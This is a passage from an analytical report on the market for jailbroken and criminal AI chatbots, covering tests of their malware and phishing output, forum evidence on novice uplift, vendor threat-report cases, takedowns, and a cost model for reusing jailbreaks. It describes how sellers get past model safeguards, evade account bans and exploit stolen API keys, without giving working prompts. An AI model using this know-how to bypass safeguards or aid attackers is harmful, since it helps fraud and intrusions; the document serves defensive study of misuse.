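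Buyers still risk being scammed. Hughes and colleagues noticed more obvious scams on cybercrime forums in the first half of 2026, generally fake offers of access to Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group whose customers thought they were buying Claude at a discount. The group sent their messages to a different model and gave them software that stole their Anthropic logins. It then sold the logins to other resellers.

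### What the working services produced

Lin and colleagues tested the nine services they obtained, using requests from the sellers' own advertisements, which often included screenshots of a request and the chatbot's answer. This choice probably favoured the services, since sellers presumably advertise with examples that work. The researchers used 21 requests for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for scam web pages, and sent each one three times.

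The researchers scored the answers in stages. An answer first had to be what was requested, such as code instead of a refusal. Code then had to compile, meaning a computer could turn it into a program without finding errors in how it was written. A web page had to load in a browser, and an email had to pass a readability formula. They then checked whether antivirus scanners or a spam filter recognised the result. The percentages below are shares of all answers, including refusals.

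| Service | Advertised price | Code that compiled | Readable emails | Readable emails that passed the spam filter | Working scam pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 65% | 87% | 13% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 57% | 93% | 27% | 20% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | 100% | 67% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | 29% | 27% | 0% | 13% |
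| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | 11% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 0% | 27% |

A buyer couldn't have predicted these results from the price. BadGPT cost nearly twice as much as EscapeGPT and did worse at everything. Both services and XXXGPT appear to have used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so the difference probably came from how well each seller had got around the model's safeguards. Some of the supposedly unrestricted chatbots still refused many requests. BadGPT, CodeGPT and MakerGPT produced no page for four of the five scam page requests.

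A program that compiles may still be harmless, or it may attempt something harmful and fail. Harmless programs also pass antivirus scans. Two security professionals spent four days examining 30 pieces of code that had compiled and escaped detection, along with 30 scam pages. Four of the programs were harmless, and the other 26 had some malicious function, such as deleting files or stealing browser cookies.

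The services did much worse when they had to attack a particular target. Lin and colleagues asked them for exploits for two published flaws in VICIdial, a call-centre program, and set up a vulnerable copy to test them on. The services wrote 50 exploits, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Only five of the 22 contained the right kind of attack. Most of the others either printed a description of the flaw or downloaded the web page about it. An unskilled buyer who ran one of these programs and saw text about the flaw on the screen might have thought the attack was working.

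The researchers then tried these programs, and 17 written for a third flaw, on a deliberately insecure training system. Seven succeeded, all from XXXGPT and BadGPT. These services had two of the lowest compilation rates, so the compilation rate was a poor predictor of which services could write a working exploit. The seven were basic exploits of the sort that hacking courses teach.

A buyer in 2023 might have done better by copying an old phishing email than by asking one of these chatbots to write one. Lin and colleagues showed 83 Americans a mixture of legitimate messages, phishing emails from the services, and phishing emails that criminals had used before GPT-3.5 existed. The participants recognised 78% of the chatbot emails as phishing, compared with 69% of the older ones. For scam websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. The chatbot emails more often made urgent demands for personal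 information, which many people know to distrust, while the older ones tended to invite a reply or offer a document. Real victims might respond differently, because the participants knew they were looking for fraud and couldn't see sender addresses or web addresses.

None of this measures uplift directly, because researchers typed the requests. They also sent each request on its own, whereas a customer who noticed that the code was broken could have pasted in the error message and asked for a correction. The models are also very old. Most of these sellers had nothing better than GPT-3.5, and current models are far better at writing code that works.

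### Beginners on the forums

Hughes and colleagues studied what people on cybercrime forums said about using AI. They searched for AI-related words in CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. In many of them, AI came up only in passing.

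The researchers drew 600 threads by random sampling and added 2,603 that a language model had flagged as being about coding or hacking with AI. They read these 3,203 threads closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others. The model was also meant to identify threads in which AI had helped somebody overcome a barrier, but it got those labels wrong almost every time, so the researchers relied on their own reading. They warn that the flagged threads made coding with AI look much more common than it was. This bias is useful for judging uplift, because beginners who had learned to hack with AI should have been especially likely to turn up in those threads, and the researchers still found hardly any.

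The researchers found a lot of interest in jailbroken chatbots but little sign that anyone benefited much from them. People asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, and posted conversations in which a chatbot discussed something illegal, usually in very general terms. Reviewers often said that the products weren't particularly useful and that the code needed a lot of expert correction. The researchers saw no significant evidence of beginners using the products to learn hacking or build a working tool. Discussion of these products declined from early 2024. People claiming to be the developers of one famous service wrote that anyone could get the same or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT themselves.

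Forum members who could already program were more positive about ordinary chatbots. One had spent an hour trying ten scripts for downloading and summarising emails without finding one that did quite what he wanted. ChatGPT then wrote one that worked the first time. Most of these stories were about general programming for legitimate jobs or hobbies. Several people pointed out that you have to know roughly how code works to ask for the right thing and find what has broken. When one member posted a method for hiding malware with the help of the Chinese model DeepSeek, another replied that threat analysts would be delighted if criminals now worked this way.

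Beginners already had an alternative that required none of this knowledge. Scripts for common attacks circulate on the forums, and their makers sell them or give them away once they have become less effective. Somebody else has usually fixed the mistakes in such a script, and other members can say whether it works, whereas a chatbot gives the beginner a new program that nobody has tested. Hughes and colleagues also think coding rarely held criminals back, since making money and avoiding bans took more effort.

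AI was more useful in fraud and small online moneymaking schemes. Forum members used it to fill websites with articles that would attract advertising, to write e-books and to talk to the targets of romance scams. This work doesn't require programming, and AI is good at producing a lot of passable text. The work still involved a lot of editing and account management, and many people complained that they were earning less because everyone else was doing the same thing. A typical scheme might bring in a few hundred dollars a week.

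Rapid7 gives a more alarming account of the same sort of use. It says most FraudGPT buyers want help with fraud, not complex malware, and that the service lets entry-level scammers send large numbers of flawless messages. Rapid7 offers no tests to support this, and it sells security products. But its claim about what buyers want agrees with what Hughes and colleagues found.

### Learning to hack from other people

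Hughes and colleagues also argue against the idea of a chatbot as a hacking teacher on the grounds that people learn to hack from one another. Beginners join a forum and pick up the habits of more experienced members. Many want to belong to the group at least as much as they want the knowledge. One forum member, annoyed by AI-written posts, said he came there for human interaction and could find a chatbot elsewhere.

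The researchers think much of the excitement over jailbroken chatbots was part of this social life. Trying one and posting the result was a way to take part, like installing a hacker's operating system or buying a cheap attack tool to show off. This would explain why many people asked for access but few reported doing anything with it.

The argument is persuasive for teenagers who want to become hackers. It is weaker for people who only want to make money or attack a particular victim. They may not mind learning nothing, and they would have less reason to join a forum where researchers could find them.

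### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read a new sample of 575. The biggest change was that coding with Claude became normal on the forums from January, much as it did in legitimate software companies. Members advertised and requested AI skills, and some handled routine administration with AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps by themselves.

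Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of the tools. Others finished a program with AI's help but couldn't make money from it. Software prices were falling and freelance work was harder to find, so producing code quickly was no longer much of an advantage. The researchers concluded that AI coding had spread widely but that only people with existing skills were using it effectively. This part of the study rests on much less close reading than the first.

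Hughes and colleagues also cite a February 2026 study by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette that analysed 160 forum threads from a security company's collection. It too found a lot of talk about jailbreaking mainstream models and very little successful use of specialised criminal ones.

### Beginners in the threat reports

AI companies have their users' conversations with the model, which forum researchers can't see. Anthropic has published several cases in which people with little skill seem to have achieved a lot.

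Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an early case. A user with limited coding ability started with a basic set of tools, probably downloaded, and added facial recognition and dark web searches. The user also turned a simple script for generating malware into a full program with a graphical interface, designed to produce malware that security software wouldn't detect. Anthropic banned the account but couldn't confirm that anyone had used the malware on a victim.

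Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller in Britain who had been advertising ransomware on the forums Dread, CryptBB and Nulled since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a complete kit with a control panel cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The seller appeared unable to write the encryption or fix problems without Claude, yet Anthropic judged the ransomware capable. The report mentions no buyers or victims, so the case is good evidence that an unskilled person could make a plausible product, but not that the product made money or worked in an attack.

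Better evidence of lasting results comes from a case that didn't involve hacking. The same report says that North Korean workers who couldn't write basic code or professional English were using Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at foreign companies. North Korea had previously needed years to train such workers. According to Anthropic, the workers using Claude passed technical interviews and satisfied their employers. If so, AI made up for missing skill over months of ordinary work that somebody was presumably checking.

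Anthropic also found a Telegram bot marketed for romance scams. It had more than 10,000 monthly users and offered several companies' models, including Claude for emotionally intelligent messages. The user count doesn't show how many people used it to scam someone successfully. A product like this suits unskilled buyers much better than a chatbot that writes exploits, because a romance scammer has little need to understand the technology and can tell from the victim's reply whether a message worked.

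By September 2026, Anthropic was saying that sophisticated attacks no longer required sophisticated attackers. One of its main examples is a French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks that spring. The activist worked alone with Claude, for a month entirely on stolen API keys, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen data included about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which listed people's political opinions. The activist put much of the material into a search engine that finds members of a political movement by name.

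This attack had real victims, and one person did work that would previously have taken a team, but it is less clear that the person was unskilled. The activist built a custom scanner to find exposed keys and used a previously undocumented WordPress flaw, which Claude helped turn into an exploit. Anthropic doesn't say what the activist could have done without AI. Similar doubts apply to a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations in 2025 and demanded payments from them, sometimes of more than $500,000. That attacker gave Claude a file of preferred methods, which suggests some experience. Anthropic says the people directing the AI in other 2026 cases often didn't understand the networks it was searching for them, but they may still have known a good deal about stealing data.

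### Skill and risk in 832 accounts

Individual cases can't show how common this is, and Anthropic says it chose the ones in its September report because they were notable, not typical. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined a broader set of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk by the user's threat profile, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share with at least medium risk rose from about 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

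Skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. ITPro reported that the least skilled users tried about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

From these numbers, AI appears to let unskilled people attempt much the same things as skilled ones. The numbers don't measure how often either group succeeds, since a user could get a high score for building malware that never reached a victim. Asking about a technique is also much easier than using it. That difference matters less when the AI can run the commands itself, as Claude Code can, and about 80% of the users had misused Claude Code.

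About two thirds of the accounts used AI to develop malware, but only 54 of them, or 6.5%, used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Such movement is much of what a ransomware affiliate has to do by hand, and using AI for it was the strongest sign of a high-risk user. Guru and colleagues say that more low- and mid-skill users were asking for help with live attacks by the second half of the year. That trend is more worrying than the number of people writing malware, because malware was already cheap to buy.

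### Why the evidence points in different directions

The two bodies of evidence partly disagree because they cover different people. Hughes and colleagues studied open forums, where someone who has found a profitable way to use AI has good reason not to announce it. The researchers reply that successful methods usually produce a trade in guides and tools, which they would have expected to see. This is reasonable, since criminals readily sell tutorials for everything else, but parts of the trade may have moved to private channels. The researchers also found their threads by searching for AI-related words, so they would have missed an advertisement for AI-written ransomware that didn't mention AI. A seller might not mention it, because buyers have no particular reason to care who wrote the code.

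Anthropic can see how somebody made a program but often can't see what happened to it afterwards. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the company's data covers only its own models and that more sophisticated attackers may use others to avoid being watched. If many of them do, few of the banned accounts will belong to skilled users, which could make skill look less important than it is. The company's incentives are also mixed. Its reports advertise its ability to catch criminals and support its warnings about AI, but they also reveal that its product helped people commit crimes.

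A fair test would give beginners the same hacking tasks with and without AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did this with biology tasks, and AI made novices about four times as accurate, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). For hacking, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) comes fairly close to such a test. It observed teams using an AI assistant in a live contest and separately tested AI agents working alone. Many teams planned to work alongside the assistant but handed it entire tasks under pressure.

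That behaviour could help beginners a great deal if the AI is good enough, since people who hand over the whole task don't need to know how to do it. But the contest compared people with autonomous agents, not beginners with and without help. Each challenge also ended with a hidden piece of text to submit, so even a player who had understood nothing could tell whether the AI had succeeded. Criminals often have no such way to check.

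The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because the unskilled people in Anthropic's cases were mostly using Claude directly, not a jailbroken chatbot bought from a criminal. Their cases are fairly good evidence that mainstream AI can make up for missing skill, at least in writing programs, but little evidence that the products on sale can. The best evidence on those products is still the failed purchases, the poor exploits of 2023 and the unimpressed forum reviews, which suggest that they help little, except probably with romance scams.

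AI may do more for unskilled buyers by increasing the supply of ordinary crimeware. The British seller's customers didn't need to write a prompt or correct any code. They could buy a finished program, as criminals have done for twenty years, but this seller could not have made it without Claude. The customers would still have had to get it onto a victim's computer and collect the ransom.

The tests from 2023 are also weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the best models of late 2026. An agent that runs its own code, reads the error messages and tries again can do much of the correcting that used to require a programmer, so many of the beginners' complaints from early 2026 may be out of date. Anthropic says none of the hacking cases in its September report involved Claude Fable or the Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against this kind of use. How much beginners gain from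 models like these will depend heavily on whether anyone can sell them a lasting way past those safeguards.

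## How patches, bans and arrests end a product's use

How long a seller can keep charging for one discovery depends largely on how the fix reaches users. A software fix protects only the people who install it, so exploit kits made money for years from flaws that already had fixes. A fix to a hosted AI model takes effect for every user at once, so a jailbreak can suddenly stop working for all of a seller's customers.

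### Fixes that people didn't install

*State of Web Exploit Kits* (Jones, 2012) lists 14 flaws that the Blackhole exploit kit could attack. Going by their catalogue numbers, ten were from 2010 or earlier, and the oldest was from 2007. Phoenix, a rival kit, still included an exploit for a flaw from 2006. Kit authors rarely used zero-days because, in Jones's view, their existing exploits worked well enough.

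Blackhole's Java exploits succeeded up to 80% of the time, even though patches for those flaws were available before any kit exploited them. That rate presumably covers only the visitors Blackhole attacked through Java, since it seems to have infected a far smaller share of all visitors.

Patching therefore made kits more expensive to use without ending their use. In the earlier example, a buyer spent $660 and paid 6.6 cents per infection. If half of the vulnerable visitors had installed the fix, the cost per infection would have doubled to 13.2 cents, which a buyer with a profitable scheme could still afford. If all of them had installed it, the buyer would have got no infections for the $660.

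Criminals updated their software much faster than their victims updated theirs. In *Driving in the Cloud* (2013), Nappa, Rafique and Caballero tracked 488 exploit servers over 11 months. Nineteen days after the release of Blackhole 2.0, they could no longer find a working server running the old version.

Browsers now mostly update themselves, but fixes for other software can still take months to reach users. Shehada and Qian, whose automated system turned published Linux fixes into attacks on Android, found a median delay of 181 days between a Linux fix and its appearance in software that Pixel owners could install. The fixes that reached Google's own Android versions of Linux took a median of only 21.5 days to get there, although a quarter took more than 60. Most of the delay came after that. An attacker who waited for each flaw to appear in the public catalogue, instead of watching for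 Linux fixes, would still have had a median of 149.5 days before Pixel owners could install the fix.

These figures understate the delay because they cover only the eight combinations of flaw and phone that received a fix. Nine others still had no fix when the study ended, after a median wait of at least 154 days.

A phone that installed every update promptly could still lack a fix. Google keeps several versions of Android's Linux core, and a phone can receive regular updates to one version while the fix is available only in another. In one case, a corrected version existed on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 still didn't have it on 15 September, after three software releases. Publicity may speed up the delivery of fixes. Once a corrected version existed, fixes for well-known flaws took a median of 96 days to reach phones and fixes for other flaws took 161 days, though these medians come from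 only three and five cases respectively.

### Servers that moved

Defenders could also go after the servers that delivered the exploits. Grier and colleagues found that the domains hosting exploit kits lasted a median of only 2.5 hours, but losing a domain didn't necessarily mean losing the server behind it. Nappa and colleagues tracked the servers by IP address instead of domain name and found a median life of 16 hours. One in ten lasted more than a week, and a few lasted up to two and a half months.

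Two thirds of the criminal operations in the study used a single server and soon ended. The rest used about six servers on average, usually one at a time, and replaced any that went down with a copy. These multi-server operations lasted a median of 5.5 days, and some went on for months. At least 60% of the servers were with cloud hosting companies, where a virtual server cost as little as $10 a month. With daily billing, a criminal whose server was shut down could lose less than a dollar.

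Nappa and colleagues also reported 19 servers to their internet providers. Twelve of the reports got no reply. The servers stayed online for another 4.3 days on average, or 3.0 days if the provider replied and 5.1 if it didn't. One provider disconnected a server immediately. Another told the researchers to complain to its customer first and come back if nothing had happened after five days. The experiment shows that defenders could achieve little by reporting servers, although the 4.3-day average isn't typical of exploit servers in general, because the researchers reported only servers that had already been running for a day.

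Google's Safe Browsing system, which warns people before they open a dangerous page, also had trouble keeping up. Grier and colleagues found that its list included only 22% of the exploit domains. The listed domains had typically been receiving visitors for 17 hours before Google added them, and they continued to receive some for another 11 hours. Google caught the rest by identifying the pages that led to them. Those pages were a better target because many were on hacked legitimate websites, and their domains had been in use for a median of 44 days.

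None of these measures affected the exploit, so the kit's author could use it on any number of new servers until enough people had installed the fix.

### What Blackhole's end changed

In October 2013 Russian police arrested Blackhole's author, who called himself Paunch. Krebs on Security reported that he had more than 1,000 customers and had been earning about $50,000 a month. The site also linked him to Cool, the kit that rented for $10,000 a month. In 2016 a Russian court sentenced him to seven years in a penal colony.

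Renting out the kit had protected Paunch's code from copying, but it had also made his customers dependent on him. When the updates stopped, Blackhole soon fell out of use. The trade survived, as Grier and colleagues had expected, because many other kits could replace any that disappeared. Customers moved to rivals such as Magnitude, and within two years Angler was the leading kit.

Angler disappeared in June 2016, soon after Russian police arrested about 50 suspected members of a gang called Lurk. The security company Kaspersky later said the gang was behind the kit. This time the trade never fully recovered, even though other kits were again available.

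Browser makers gradually removed the easiest targets for exploit kits. Chrome updated itself and ran web pages in a sandbox, which limits what an exploit can reach even if it works. In 2015 it also dropped the technology that Java's plug-in depended on. Adobe stopped supporting Flash at the end of 2020, and Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022. To attack an up-to-date browser, a kit author now needed several exploits that worked together, which old public code rarely provided.

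The arrests and the browser changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. But the 2013 arrest, when vulnerable plug-ins were still widespread, mostly sent customers to other sellers. This suggests that safer browsers contributed more to the lasting reduction in use.

### Booters that came back

Police have acted against booters often enough for researchers to measure the results. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of arrests, court cases and website seizures. Publicity about court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. Broader actions reduced attacks for longer. After Hack Forums closed its section for booter advertisements, attacks stayed lower for 13 weeks. After an FBI operation against several booters in December 2018, they were down by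 about a third for at least ten weeks.

Vu and colleagues studied a larger international operation that seized booters' web addresses in two waves, in December 2022 and May 2023. More than half of the sites from the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all the sites from the second came back, typically within two days. The sites probably returned because many operators were still free and still had their attack servers. The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20 to 40%, but attack numbers recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had little effect.

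Booters that returned after the seizures drew 80 to 90% fewer visitors at their new addresses, and some operators left the business. But the services were so similar that customers could easily find another one.

### Jailbreaks that last a week

Jailbreaks seem to stop working much sooner than exploits did. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, members had some early successes, but frustration was widespread after late 2024. Members said new methods were increasingly hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. By the first half of 2026 the methods were becoming more elaborate, which the researchers took as a sign that AI companies' countermeasures were working fairly well.

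At that rate, someone selling monthly subscriptions would need between four and ten new jailbreaks a month. Blackhole's author released about ten versions of his exploit kit in two years. Defenders destroyed an exploit kit's domains and servers within hours, but those cost little to replace, and the part that took skill to make could last for years. Jailbreaks also take skill to make, and their sellers have to keep making new ones.

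The lifetimes are based on forum members' impressions, not on daily tests of the same prompts. They also describe methods shared on forums that AI companies can read. A seller who keeps a prompt hidden on a server may be able to use it for longer, unless the AI company notices the pattern in its own records.

Hughes and colleagues argue that safeguards are useful even if people regularly get around them, because the constant need for new methods adds enough cost and trouble to prevent criminals from building large automated businesses on a jailbroken model. As evidence, the researchers point to people who charge for making sexual images of real women without their consent. Customers would have less reason to pay if any image generator would do it. The researchers suggest tracking the prices of such services as a rough measure of how well safeguards work. Some customers pay for convenience,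 so prices would not reflect safeguards alone.

Account bans are a similar nuisance. A banned user can buy another account on the forums, where members actively trade accounts and sell services for evading bans. Since January 2026 members have also talked more about phone farms (collections of phones controlled by software) and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Both help people get around restrictions tied to a device. Experienced spammers already know how to use these tools, but a beginner has to learn or pay someone.

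### When the model itself disappears

A jailbreak also stops being useful when the model it works on is retired. On 4 January 2024 OpenAI retired two of its older models, and three of the nine criminal services that Lin and colleagues had obtained (WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT) stopped working. The retirement was routine, and its effect on these services was largely incidental.

Two of the three, WolfGPT and Evil-GPT, came as source code for a one-time payment of $150 and $10 respectively. Each program sent requests to a particular OpenAI model. A programmer could have tried switching it to a newer model, but a buyer who couldn't program had no obvious way to repair it. With a rented service, the seller can make that change.

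BadGPT and EscapeGPT became unavailable when their websites shut down, and by March 2024 only four of the nine services were still accessible. Three of these relied on jailbreak prompts and one, FreedomGPT, appeared to use an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Buyers would have had trouble telling which services still worked, because 24 of the 25 advertisements were still online.

Hosting platforms can remove jailbroken chatbots, but they don't always do so when told about them. Lin and colleagues reported such chatbots to Poe and FlowGPT. Poe asked for their names in November 2023, but 87 of the 125 on its website were still available at the end of the study. FlowGPT didn't reply, and 63 of the 73 on its website remained.

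### Microsoft and Storm-2139

An AI company or its customer can cancel a stolen API key in moments, cutting off everyone who uses it. The thief then needs another key, so Microsoft went to court to stop one group that kept finding them. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025) reports that the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, collected login details that customers had accidentally exposed online, used them to get into AI services including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and altered what the services would do. The group then resold the access with detailed instructions. The buyers mostly made sexual images, often of celebrities who hadn't consented.

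The group divided its work much as exploit kit sellers did. Creators wrote the tools, and providers adapted and sold them, often at several price levels. Users made the images.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website the group depended on. Masada announced the case in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* in January 2025, after the court unsealed the complaint. Microsoft also cut off the group's access and strengthened its safeguards, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Cracks Down on Malicious Copilot AI Use*.

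Members of the group then speculated about who the ten defendants were. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others apparently emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. One sender claimed that a service run by rivals had more than 3,500 users, but had an obvious reason to exaggerate. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

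Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations, says the seizures cut off the group's income. The quarrels suggest that the case did disrupt the group, at least for a while. But Microsoft is judging its own work, and unlike with booters, there is no independent count of the group's activity before and after. Buyers could also go to other sellers, since Hughes and colleagues found many people reselling AI accounts.

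In two other Microsoft cases, enforcement continued after the company seized domains. In November 2024 it seized 240 domains from a group selling phishing kits, and an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison in February 2026. In May 2025 Microsoft and its partners seized about 2,300 domains belonging to Lumma, a rented program for stealing passwords. Microsoft has since added Lumma to an automated programme that keeps taking down new infrastructure, which suggests that one seizure was not enough.

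### Copies that nobody can recall

None of these methods can remove an open-weight model from the computers of people who downloaded it. Its developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch, so the best chance to limit misuse comes before release. Hughes and colleagues found that forum discussion had moved towards sharing well-established jailbreaks for such models. A jailbreak that works on a downloaded copy will keep working, because the model is "frozen in time".

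These models are slower, need powerful computers and generally give much worse answers. But they improve with each release. Positive Technologies and ITMO University estimated that these models catch up with closed ones on hacking tasks in 5 to 13 months.

If a hosted model can do something that no open model can, fixing a jailbreak takes that ability away from the people who relied on it, but probably only for some months, until an open model can do much the same. Beginners without a powerful computer would still have to rent access to the open model, and a hosting company or the police can shut a rented service down.

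People who lose a jailbreak on one hosted model can also try another company's model. Safeguards differ widely between companies, and in the posts Hughes and colleagues read, many forum members described DeepSeek's safeguards as lighter than those on American models. Wrapper sellers can switch models for their customers. KawaiiGPT already uses models from several companies, so a ban by one of them wouldn't necessarily shut it down.

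## What makes a jailbreak reusable

A jailbreak may not work when a seller switches to another company's model. Even on the original model, it may work for one question and fail on the next, or work only for the person who found it. These limits affect what the seller can offer and who can use it.

### Five kinds of reuse

| Reuse across | The jailbreak still works when | What may stop it |
|---|---|---|
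| Questions | The user asks for something else in the same field | Filters that are stricter about some topics |
| Users | Somebody else tries it from another account | Stricter treatment of suspicious accounts |
| Models | The target is a different model | Different training and filters |
| Time | The developer has updated its safeguards | A fix aimed at the jailbreak |
| Skill levels | The user doesn't understand how it works | Steps that need judgement or adjustment |

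A jailbreak can be reliable without being easy to use, or the reverse. Suppose a method gets answers to every question in a field, but only if an expert reads each reply and decides what to send next. The expert could answer customers' questions for a fee, but a beginner who bought the method couldn't use it. Another jailbreak might be a short text that anyone can paste, but it might work on one question and fail on the next. It would be easy to sell but nearly useless for a long project.

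A "universal" jailbreak is usually one that works across a wide range of questions. It may still be hard to use, and it may stop working within a week.

Whether a jailbreak works for other users can depend on their accounts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The same text may therefore fail for a flagged customer even if it works for others.

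Anthropic distinguishes expertise in using language models from expertise in hacking, and its draft severity scale covers them separately. Beginners need a jailbreak that requires neither. One that works on the first try might produce material that only an experienced hacker could use, and one that produces a finished tool suitable for a beginner might take hours of skilled prompting.

### Spreading the cost of discovery

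The price of a single use depends largely on how many uses share the cost of finding the jailbreak:

cost per use = F ÷ n + v

The average cost per use of a jailbreak is F/n + v, where F is the cost of finding it, n is the number of times it is used before the developer fixes it, and v is the added cost of each use, such as the model's fees. Suppose F is $10,000 and v is $5. The average cost is $10,005 if the jailbreak works once and $15 if it works a thousand times.

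The user's time also counts toward v. If every question needed half an hour from an expert who charges $100 an hour, v would rise to $55 and a thousand uses would cost $65 each. Adding customers wouldn't reduce the $50 of expert time in each use. A jailbreak that takes no skill to run is therefore cheaper to use, even if it cost just as much to find.

The seller has to pay F before knowing n, which is the number of uses per day multiplied by the number of days the jailbreak lasts. At 500 uses a day, each use would cost the seller $25 if the jailbreak were fixed after one day, and $7.86 if it were fixed after a week, which is about as long as forum members say jailbreaks last.

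### Thirty questions in a row

The formula treats every use as separately valuable. That suits someone who wants phishing emails, because nine good emails are still useful if the tenth request fails, but not a project in which every step has to work. Anthropic gives harm that depends on several steps as a reason to score breadth, because a broader technique is more likely to cover them all.

A hypothetical project needs answers to 30 questions. If each question has the same chance p of being answered, and the results are independent, the chance of getting all 30 answers is p³⁰.

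| Chance per question | All 30, with one try each | All 30, with up to three tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0000002 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.0002 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.74 | Nearly 1 |

With one try per question, a jailbreak that works 60% of the time would complete about one such project in five million. Three independent tries per question raise the chance of success on each question from 0.6 to 0.936, since all three fail with a probability of 0.4³, or 0.064. The chance of completing the project then rises to about 0.14.

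Retries also give the developer more chances to notice the attacker. An attacker who stops at the first success on each question would make about 47 attempts on average instead of 30. If each attempt carried a 1% risk of a ban that ended the project, the overall chance of success would fall from 0.14 to 0.09. At a 5% risk, it would fall to about 0.015.

The independence assumption matters at least as much as the numbers. A filter may block the same questions every time. If a jailbreak always works on 18 of the 30 questions and never on the other 12, its average success rate is still 60%, but retrying will never finish the project. Success may instead depend on something that affects all the questions at once, such as whether the developer has installed a new filter that day. The jailbreak might then work on all 30 questions 60% of the time and on none the rest of the time, which would give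 the project a 60% chance of success.

Retries also help only if the attacker notices the failures, and a beginner may miss a wrong answer.

OpenAI measures resistance to retries by giving automated attackers a fixed number of attempts. The model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. The test excludes the filters and other safeguards that surround the model in normal use, so an attacker outside the company would face more obstacles.

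### Prompts that circulated in 2023

Early jailbreaks were often reusable in nearly every way. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 803 accounts. Most shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each.

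The researchers tested prompts from this collection on six models, using 13 kinds of questions that OpenAI's rules prohibited. Five of the prompts succeeded 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days. Anyone could copy and use them without knowing why they worked.

Most prompts were less dependable, and their effect varied with the type of question. GPT-3.5 answered fewer than 1% of questions about fraud when asked directly and 63% with a typical jailbreak prompt. It answered 78% of requests for legal opinions with or without the jailbreak.

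The same prompts also worked better on some models than on others. Average success was 69% on GPT-4 but 56% on Google's PaLM 2. PaLM 2 answered 69% of sexual questions without a jailbreak but only 45% with one. The open-weight model Dolly answered 86% of all the questions without a jailbreak, so there was little to bypass. Some jailbreaks do transfer between models. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* mentions jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that also worked on leading systems.

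The prompts' average success rate on GPT-3.5 was 69% with the March 2023 version and 67% with the June version, but fell to 10% with the November version. The November version still answered direct questions about as often as before, but it refused the old jailbreak prompts even when the researchers attached a harmless arithmetic problem. This suggests that OpenAI had found a way to recognise the prompts themselves. Light rewording partly undid the fix, raising the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%, but no form of rewording brought the average above 39%.

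Beginners in those years may not have needed a seller. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had 92 people from varied backgrounds write their own jailbreaks, and found that they often succeeded regardless of how much they knew about language models. Someone who can write a jailbreak gains little from buying one, except perhaps time. Like the collected prompts, this is evidence about models from 2023, when safeguards were much weaker.

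### What it cost to find one in 2026

By July 2026, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak depended heavily on the model. Of four leading models, FAR.AI estimated the cost at $58 for the weakest, xAI's Grok 4.5, and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It couldn't break Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

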